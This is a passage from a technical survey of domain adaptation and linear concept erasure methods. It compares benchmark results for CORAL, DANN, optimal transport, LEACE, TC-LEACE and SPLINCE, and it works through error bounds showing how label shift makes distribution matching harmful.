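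| CORAL (fixed vectors) | 61.9 | 96.2 | 99.5 |

Adversarial training did best on the hard shift from product-page images to webcam images. On the two easy shifts, all three trained methods scored below the network without adaptation. The scores come from papers that used different training procedures, so small gaps mean little.

### Tuning without target labels

Most of these methods have settings such as $\lambda$ that must be chosen without target labels. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that accuracy on the source is a biased guide when the domains are far apart. It also questions tuning on a few labelled target examples, since training on them would often help more.

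Tuning can affect results more than the choice of method. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that algorithms tuned with target labels differed less than people had thought, and that tuning without those labels reduced accuracy by much more than the differences between algorithms. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for networks that approximate physical simulations, also cites several studies in which the choice of settings often mattered more than the method.

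Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, measured how much accuracy is lost on brain scans and chest X-rays when a model is chosen without target labels. They trained ten algorithms, including MMD and DANN, with several settings and saved 150 versions of each. Choosing the best version with target labels gave an average accuracy of 90.8% over seven shifts. Choosing by source accuracy gave 80.7%, and the best existing label-free score gave 81.5%. Their own rule, which picks the version that agrees most with the combined prediction of versions that other scores rank highly, reached 84.5%.

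Lalou and colleagues compared several label-free scores across their datasets. The best was circular validation, which adapts from source to target, predicts target labels, then adapts back and checks whether this recovers the original source labels. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.71, while three of the other scores had correlations of at most 0.06. Circular validation can still fail badly, because it would give a perfect score to a method that swaps two classes when adapting to the target and swaps them back when adapting to the source.

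*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how much people like images, uses a different rule for DANN. It adjusts the training schedule until the discriminator's accuracy fluctuates around 50%. Accuracy at that level suggests that the discriminator can't tell the domains apart, but it doesn't show whether the right classes have been matched.

### Fixed vectors under realistic tuning

*SKADA-Bench* provides the broadest comparison of edits to fixed vectors. Lalou and colleagues tested 20 methods on 51 real shifts, choosing settings with label-free scores and measuring accuracy on separate test data. But they used target accuracy to decide which score worked best overall for each method, so the results are slightly optimistic.

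The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is for a classifier trained on target labels, and a lower rank is better.

| Data | No adaptation | CORAL | Gaussian map | Exact transport | Entropic transport | Class-regularised transport | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 photos | 65 | 65 | 66 | 60 | 64 | – | 89 |
| Office-Home photos | 56 | 57 | 57 | 51 | 58 | 53 | 80 |
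| Handwritten digits | 54 | 62 | 64 | 61 | 60 | 62 | 96 |
| Newsgroup posts | 59 | 73 | 82 | 76 | 83 | 97 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | 70 | 70 | 70 | 68 | 62 | 68 | 73 |
| Mushrooms | 72 | 72 | 76 | 63 | 75 | 82 | 100 |
| Phishing sites | 91 | 92 | 91 | 84 | 86 | 89 | 97 |
| Brain signals | 55 | 62 | 61 | 47 | 54 | 52 | 64 |
| Average rank | 10.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 1.6 |

The Gaussian map had the best average rank of the adaptation methods, followed by CORAL. Neither did noticeably worse than no adaptation on any dataset. Exact transport reduced accuracy on six of the eight datasets. Class-regularised transport had the largest gains, on newsgroups and mushrooms, but did slightly worse than no adaptation on four datasets. It finished on seven datasets, where its average accuracy was about 72%, the same as the Gaussian map's, so the Gaussian map's advantage is that it is less likely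 to reduce accuracy.

Tuning explains part of the difference. Lalou and colleagues found that entropic and class-regularised transport could lose up to 10 percentage points when their settings were chosen without target labels. The number of classes may also matter, since transport did poorly on Office31 and Office-Home, which have dozens of classes and so more ways to pair vectors wrongly.

Another method, MMD-LS, fits a scale and a shift that minimise the MMD. It reached 97% on newsgroups and 85% on mushrooms, but only 63% on Amazon reviews and 50% on brain signals. Using a simple map evidently doesn't make an edit safe. *SKADA-Bench* did not include an edit that only shifts the mean, so we can't tell from it how much of the Gaussian map's gain comes from matching the covariance.

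On simulated data, the effect on accuracy depended on the type of shift. Under conditional shift, CORAL and the Gaussian map raised accuracy from 66% to 76%, and exact transport raised it to 82%, as high as training on target labels. Under covariate shift, all three reduced it from 88% to between 72% and 74%, because a vector's position then determines its label probabilities, and moving a labelled vector puts its label in the wrong place. All three methods also reduced accuracy under label shift.

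In the subspace simulation, which had two classes, the target was a mirror image of the source. A classifier without adaptation was 19% accurate, and exact transport reduced its accuracy to 2%. This was an extreme case of the misplaced-nurses problem, because the map paired almost every vector with the wrong class.

### Trained encoders under realistic tuning

Lalou and colleagues also trained encoders on four of the datasets. DeepJDOT uses optimal transport with a cost that depends on both the vectors and the labels. MCC trains the network to confuse classes less on the target domain, without comparing the domains' distributions.

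| Method | Digits | Office31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, trained encoder | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Deep CORAL | 93 | 77 | 59 | 54 |
| DAN | 86 | 75 | 56 | 53 |
| DANN | 90 | 79 | 59 | 41 |
| DeepJDOT | 90 | 82 | 62 | 54 |
| MCC | 93 | 83 | 66 | 53 |
| Gaussian map, fixed vectors | 64 | 60 | 57 | 61 |

On digits, every trained encoder beat the Gaussian map by more than 20 points, but so did the trained encoder without adaptation, so most of the advantage came from better features. On brain signals, with only 288 examples per domain, the Gaussian map beat all of the trained encoders. Among the trained methods, matching more of the distribution did not consistently help. Deep CORAL equalled or beat DAN on all four datasets, but DeepJDOT beat Deep CORAL on the two sets of photographs. These experiments used only one train-test split, so small differences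 may be noise.

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested CORAL and DANN on shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and new countries. Their version of CORAL trains an encoder to match both means and covariances. They chose settings on labelled data from separate validation domains, without using the target labels. Higher scores are better in every row.

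| Task | Measure | No adaptation | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| Land use, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Wealth, new countries | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Molecules, new structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Reviews, new users | 10th percentile accuracy | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
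| Wildlife, new cameras | F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |

Neither method beat ordinary training on any task. The unlabelled wildlife images came from cameras other than the target ones, so that row is a harder test than usual domain adaptation. The tumour results varied by 7 to 9 points between runs, but the drops in performance on wealth and molecules are large compared with the variation between runs. A coding error is unlikely to explain DANN's results, because the same implementation beat ordinary training on a standard shift from photographs to sketches.

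In domain generalisation, there are no target data, so methods match several source domains to one another in the hope that a new domain will also match them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks, some of them with DANN, CORAL or MMD. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best methods. On Office-Home, for example, it averaged 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published result. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

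Better training can also help more than alignment when unlabelled target data are available. On the tumour task, Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% only by randomly altering properties of the training images, such as colour. Pre-training the network on unlabelled images from the target hospital raised it further, to 91.4%. *PAS* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which the best pre-trained networks, using no target data, outperformed the best adaptation methods. When the researchers combined pre-training with adaptation, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones, but no method was best on every benchmark and adaptation sometimes reduced accuracy.

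## What happens when the groups differ in the labels one wants to predict?

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two classes, A and B. Class A makes up 50% of the source photographs and 90% of the target photographs, and in the target the two classes occupy separate regions of the representation space. An edit that gives the source exactly the target's distribution must put 90% of the source vectors in class A's region. Only 50% of the source vectors belong to class A, so at least 40% of them end up in that region with the label B. This is true of every edit that matches the distributions exactly, however much data there is.

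Under such a label shift, optimal transport can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose that on one coordinate class A is centred at 0 and class B at 10 in both domains, each Gaussian with standard deviation 2. A classifier trained on the source has its threshold at 5 and is over 99% accurate on the target without any edit. The optimal transport map sends the source's median, 5, to the target's median, about 0.3. A classifier trained on the moved vectors therefore has its threshold near 0.3 and misclassifies 40% of the target.

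### A mean shift absorbs the imbalance

If the class means are $m_A$ and $m_B$ in both domains, the difference between the domain means is

$$\delta = (0.9 - 0.5)\,(m_A - m_B).$$

No edit is needed here, but a mean shift moves every source vector by 40% of the distance from class B to class A. In the example, the source mean is 5 and the target mean is 1, so the threshold moves from 5 to 1. About 31% of class A lies above 1, and the classifier misclassifies 28% of the target.

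A mean shift does less damage when the classes are better separated. With a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 2, almost nothing in class A lies above 1, so the shift does practically no harm. MiMiC would also put the threshold at 1, because it maps the source mean, where the threshold lies, to the target mean. Matching the distributions exactly would still cause 40% errors. Matching less of the distribution can therefore be safer under label shift.

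### How much error does matching force?

The same arithmetic applies to fairness. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a two-class classifier satisfies statistical parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Let the base rates be $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, and let $r$ be the share that the classifier labels positive, which parity makes the same in both groups. A group's error rate is at least the gap between its predicted and true shares, so

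$$\mathrm{Err}_1 + \mathrm{Err}_0 \;\ge\; |\pi_1 - r| + |r - \pi_0| \;\ge\; |\pi_1 - \pi_0| .$$

At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the difference or more.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses a set of hospital chest X-rays with very different base rates. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) appears in 88% of the images that show a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition, and in 11% of the others. Under statistical parity, the error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 77%. Overall accuracy might not reveal this, because only 7.4% of the images show a tube. A classifier could be wrong about 77% of those images, right about all the others, and still have an overall error rate of 5.7%.

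The bound applies to every classifier that satisfies parity, whatever edit produced it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers other fairness conditions that a perfect classifier can meet even when base rates differ. These include accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups, and equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

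For domain adaptation, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar bound that also covers imperfect matching. Let $Y_s$ and $Y_t$ be the true labels in the source and target, and $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ the edited vectors. For a two-class task,

$$\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_t \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_s, Y_t) - d_{JS}(Z_s, Z_t)\big)^2 ,$$

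provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are the error rates in the two domains, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If the vectors match exactly, the second distance is zero, and reducing the source error can then only push the minimum target error up. The bound also holds when each domain has its own edit, so moving only the source vectors does not avoid it.

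This bound is often loose. When the class shares are 50% and 90% and the match is exact, it gives a minimum error of only 7.3%. Zhao and Gordon's argument, applied to domains instead of groups, gives a minimum of 40%, which is exactly the error the transport map caused in the example.

Equal class shares make both bounds zero, but the error can still be high. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source values lie between −1 and 0, with positive labels in the upper half, and target values lie between 1 and 2, with positive labels in the lower half. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains. Shifting the source mean by +1 and the target mean by −1 matches the distributions exactly, but source and target points that land on the same value then have opposite labels. Any classifier that uses the shifted values therefore has source and target error rates that add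 up to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks (DANN) to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The bound predicts this kind of conflict, but wrongly paired classes could produce the same curve, so the experiment doesn't isolate label shift as the cause.

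### The dialect experiment

Singh and colleagues varied how strongly the concept (dialect) was associated with the task label (sentiment). They used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with sentiment labels derived from emojis. Every subset had equal numbers of each dialect and each sentiment, but across subsets the share of positive tweets rose from 50% to 95% in African-American English as it fell from 50% to 5% in Standard American English. They moved the Llama2-7b vectors of the Standard American English tweets to the other dialect's distribution and trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment.

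The table uses the results in their appendix. The last column gives the highest accuracy that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows under statistical parity. These values assume that the test tweets had the same mix as the training tweets, as the rising accuracy without an edit suggests they did.

| Positive share in African-American English | TPR gap: no edit | TPR gap: mean shift | TPR gap: MiMiC | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean shift | Accuracy: MiMiC | Limit under parity |
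|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.7% | 90% |
| 70% | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 86.3% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 60% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55% |

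Both edits reduced the TPR gap in every subset. Singh and colleagues call the effect on accuracy moderate, but the accuracies in their main text differ from those in the appendix. In the appendix, accuracy fell little or not at all when sentiment and dialect were unrelated, and by 26 percentage points when the association was strongest. In the subsets at 80% and above, accuracy exceeded the limit for statistical parity, so neither edit can have achieved it.

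Accuracy falls because the mean shift, at 95%, includes 90% of the difference between negative and positive tweets. It therefore moves the Standard American English tweets, which are nearly all negative, close to the positive tweets in the other dialect. Matching the covariances as well brought no consistent further benefit, unlike with the biographies.

### Equal means can erase the task

LEACE does not guarantee statistical parity, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply to it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves a linear counterpart. Suppose first that the mean vector depends only on the task label, with mean $m_1$ for positive inputs and $m_0$ for negative ones in both groups. The mean of group $g$ is then $\pi_g m_1 + (1-\pi_g)m_0$, and the difference between the group means is

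$$\delta = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad \beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0 .$$

Here $\beta$ is the association between concept and task. If $\beta$ is nonzero, any affine edit that equalises the group means must also equalise the means of the two task classes. By the guardedness theorem, no linear predictor of the task then beats a constant guess. LEACE removes the direction of $\delta$ completely, however short $\delta$ is, so it erases the whole linear task signal even when the association is tiny.

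Real representations usually contain other information about the concept, so the group means differ in another direction too. A linear score can then keep some task signal, but at a price. Suppose a positive label raises the average score by $d$ in both groups, and let $a_g$ be group $g$'s average score among negatives. The group's overall average is $a_g + \pi_g d$. Making the two overall averages equal requires

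$$a_1 - a_0 = -\beta d .$$

In the X-ray data, $\beta$ is 0.77. If a collapsed lung raises the score by 10 points, images with a tube must score 7.7 points lower than images with the same diagnosis and no tube. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 2.3 points higher than a healthy chest without one. So if the labels are associated, a linear score that carries any information about the task cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each task class.

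A nonlinear version of the proof shows that the same conflict arises with a perfect nonlinear eraser. If the edited vectors are fully independent of the concept, any score that is informative about the task must depend on the concept within at least one task class.

### TC-LEACE equalises the means within each class

The remedy in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which finds the difference between the group means within each task class. It then removes all these differences the way LEACE removes the overall difference. With two task classes and two groups, it removes at most two directions.

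For example, suppose the first coordinate is the task label plus noise and the second is the group label plus noise. Within each task class, the groups differ only in the second coordinate. TC-LEACE replaces that coordinate with a linear estimate from the first and leaves the first unchanged. LEACE moves vectors along the overall difference between the groups, $(\beta, 1)$, so it also changes the first coordinate.

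Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels for each example, but using it requires neither, because it applies the same affine map to every vector. It does not provide linear guardedness over the whole population. After the edit, the means depend only on the task label, so the overall group means still differ by $\beta$ times the task signal. Anyone who can predict the task label can still use that prediction to guess the concept.

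Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. A hospital that shares representations for diagnosing collapsed lungs has already accepted that recipients will learn the diagnosis, and they can use it to guess who has a tube. The remaining privacy risk is that the vectors reveal more about who has a tube than the diagnosis does.

### Results on X-rays and faces

The researchers tested this case with 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In rows marked "diagnosis known", the attacker knows whether each lung has collapsed and has to detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

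| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, diagnosis known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, diagnosis known, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, but TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. Both hid the tube about equally well once the diagnosis was known, although neither stopped nonlinear attackers. The neural network lost little with either edit, so TC-LEACE mainly helps people who use linear classifiers.

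The linear classifier's performance dropped where the theory predicts. Its AUROC for separating collapsed lungs with a tube from healthy chests without one fell from 0.949 before the edit to 0.614 after LEACE. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.886 to 0.808.

After LEACE, the vectors still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives, since an attacker who knew the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.771. Ordinary probe tests would have missed this leak. A linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. On new images, the best attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. Someone who saw only these two results could easily conclude that the vectors reveal nothing more than the diagnosis.

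Another test used an edit that amounts to Oracle LEACE. The edit was meant to hide the tube, but it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. If the vectors differ by diagnosis, subtracting the overall difference between the groups creates a new difference within each diagnosis, so the edit added information about the tube.

The X-ray evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and the edit estimated one of its directions from about 100 such images. With two other models, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but it made the tube slightly easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis, by 0.025 for one model and 0.023 for the other.

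The researchers also tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with four image models. In most pairs, the two attributes were weakly associated. For the linear classifier, they measured the loss on comparisons between a person with the concept and a person without it. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, this loss averaged 0.031 to 0.039 with LEACE, and TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of it. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. The planned test over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

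One can predict the loss before applying LEACE. If the classes are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart in both groups, the edit should reduce the separation to $(1-\beta)\Delta$ for pairs that follow the association and increase it to $(1+\beta)\Delta$ for pairs that go against it. A version of this formula that allows different separations in the two groups explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss across the CelebA pairs.

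### SPLINCE keeps the task covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's requirement of equal group means and add another. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), is the smallest affine edit whose matrix $P$ satisfies

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(H, C) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(H, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(H, Y),$$

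where $C$ is the concept and $Y$ the task label. For two-valued labels, the edit exists only if the two covariances point in different directions. If the means depend only on the task label, the directions are the same and there is no solution. If the covariances are perpendicular after whitening, LEACE already meets both conditions and the two methods coincide.

Using SPLINCE instead of LEACE or SAL often makes no difference to a classifier that is retrained afterwards. All three methods send the same directions to zero, and an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of another. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained without regularisation therefore makes identical predictions after any of them. In the X-ray study, which used regularised linear classifiers, the AUROCs after SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009.

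The choice can matter with stronger regularisation, because a classifier needs large weights to use a signal that an edit has shrunk, and regularisation penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues trained regularised classifiers to recognise professors in *Bias in Bios*, varying how strongly profession was associated with gender, and tested them on biographies where the two were not associated. When the association in training was strong, SPLINCE had higher accuracy than LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

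The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE can also matter when the later weights stay fixed, as in a language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on two scores for each profession. The stereotype score reflects gender stereotypes, as with "plumber", and the factual score reflects gender that is part of the word's meaning, as with "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before any edit, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual score, the multipliers were 15.71, 12.14 and 24.27. SPLINCE kept the factual information better than LEACE, but it also made the model more sensitive to that information than before the edit, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the behaviour that depends on it.

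SPLINCE changes the original vectors more than LEACE does. The researchers report that it can distort them and sometimes fails in middle layers. Because it makes the overall group means equal and keeps the task signal, the groups must also still differ within at least one task class.

Another approach is to separate the concept from the task before erasing the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* trains a transformation to reduce how much erasing one harms the other, then applies an existing eraser. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the concept. Such a transformation can remove overlap that the model created unnecessarily, but not the conflict that arises when the concept and task labels are associated.

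### Transport that takes classes into account

With target labels, one could fit a separate transport map for each class. Class frequencies would then no longer matter, because no map would carry vectors from one class to another. Without target labels, methods of this kind use pseudo-labels, which are the current classifier's predictions for the target. If the change of domain makes the classifier confuse two classes, fitting the maps to its predictions can reinforce the mistake.

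A less demanding option is to estimate only the class frequencies. Suppose a source classifier is right 80% of the time for each class and labels 74% of the target photographs as class A. The true share $q$ of class A in the target then satisfies $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.74$, so $q = 0.9$. Weighting source photographs by 1.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B makes the source 90% class A too, so matching the distributions exactly no longer requires moving vectors from one class to the other.

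But this estimate assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, and if that were true, there would have been no reason to move the vectors. Zhao and colleagues cite work that corrects for changes in both how often each class occurs and how it looks, as long as the changes in looks follow certain parametric forms. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* lists it as an open problem to determine when label distributions can be aligned without target labels. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless calls methods that only align the vectors and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

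Reweighting also doesn't remove the risk that classes will be swapped. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transferring models from simulation to the real world, distinguishes this failure from the mixing that label shift causes.

Joint transport tries to prevent swaps by including labels in the cost of matching source vector $x_i$ to target vector $x_j$:

$$C_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \eta\, L(y_i, \hat y_j).$$

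Here $y_i$ is the source label, $\hat y_j$ is the target pseudo-label, and $L$ penalises disagreement between them. DeepJDOT uses such a cost. Fitting alternates between finding the best coupling and training the classifier to agree with it. But label shift remains a problem if the coupling must use all the mass in both domains. If class A makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, at least 40% of the mass must be matched across classes. Training the classifier to agree with this coupling then pushes it towards labelling only half of the target as class A.

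Unbalanced transport drops the requirement to use all the mass. If $a$ and $b$ are the source and target masses, and $P\mathbf{1}$ and $P^\top\mathbf{1}$ are the row and column totals of the coupling, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\mathbf{1}\,\|\,a) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P^\top\mathbf{1}\,\|\,b),$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the totals are from the original masses. A smaller $\tau$ makes it cheaper to leave mass unmatched. Treat the two classes in the opening example as single points at 0 and 10, with squared distance as the cost. For any $\tau$ below about 91, no mass moves between the classes, so label shift does no harm.

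The same freedom can cause wrong pairings. Suppose instead that both domains are half class A, but the new domain adds 8 to every vector, so the target classes are at 8 and 18. Ordinary transport pairs the classes correctly because it must match all the mass and it preserves order. With $\tau = 10$, unbalanced transport matches source class B, at 10, with target class A, at 8, and leaves almost everything else unmatched. A small $\tau$ therefore suits changes in class frequency and a large one suits changes in appearance, but it is hard to tell which has occurred without target labels.
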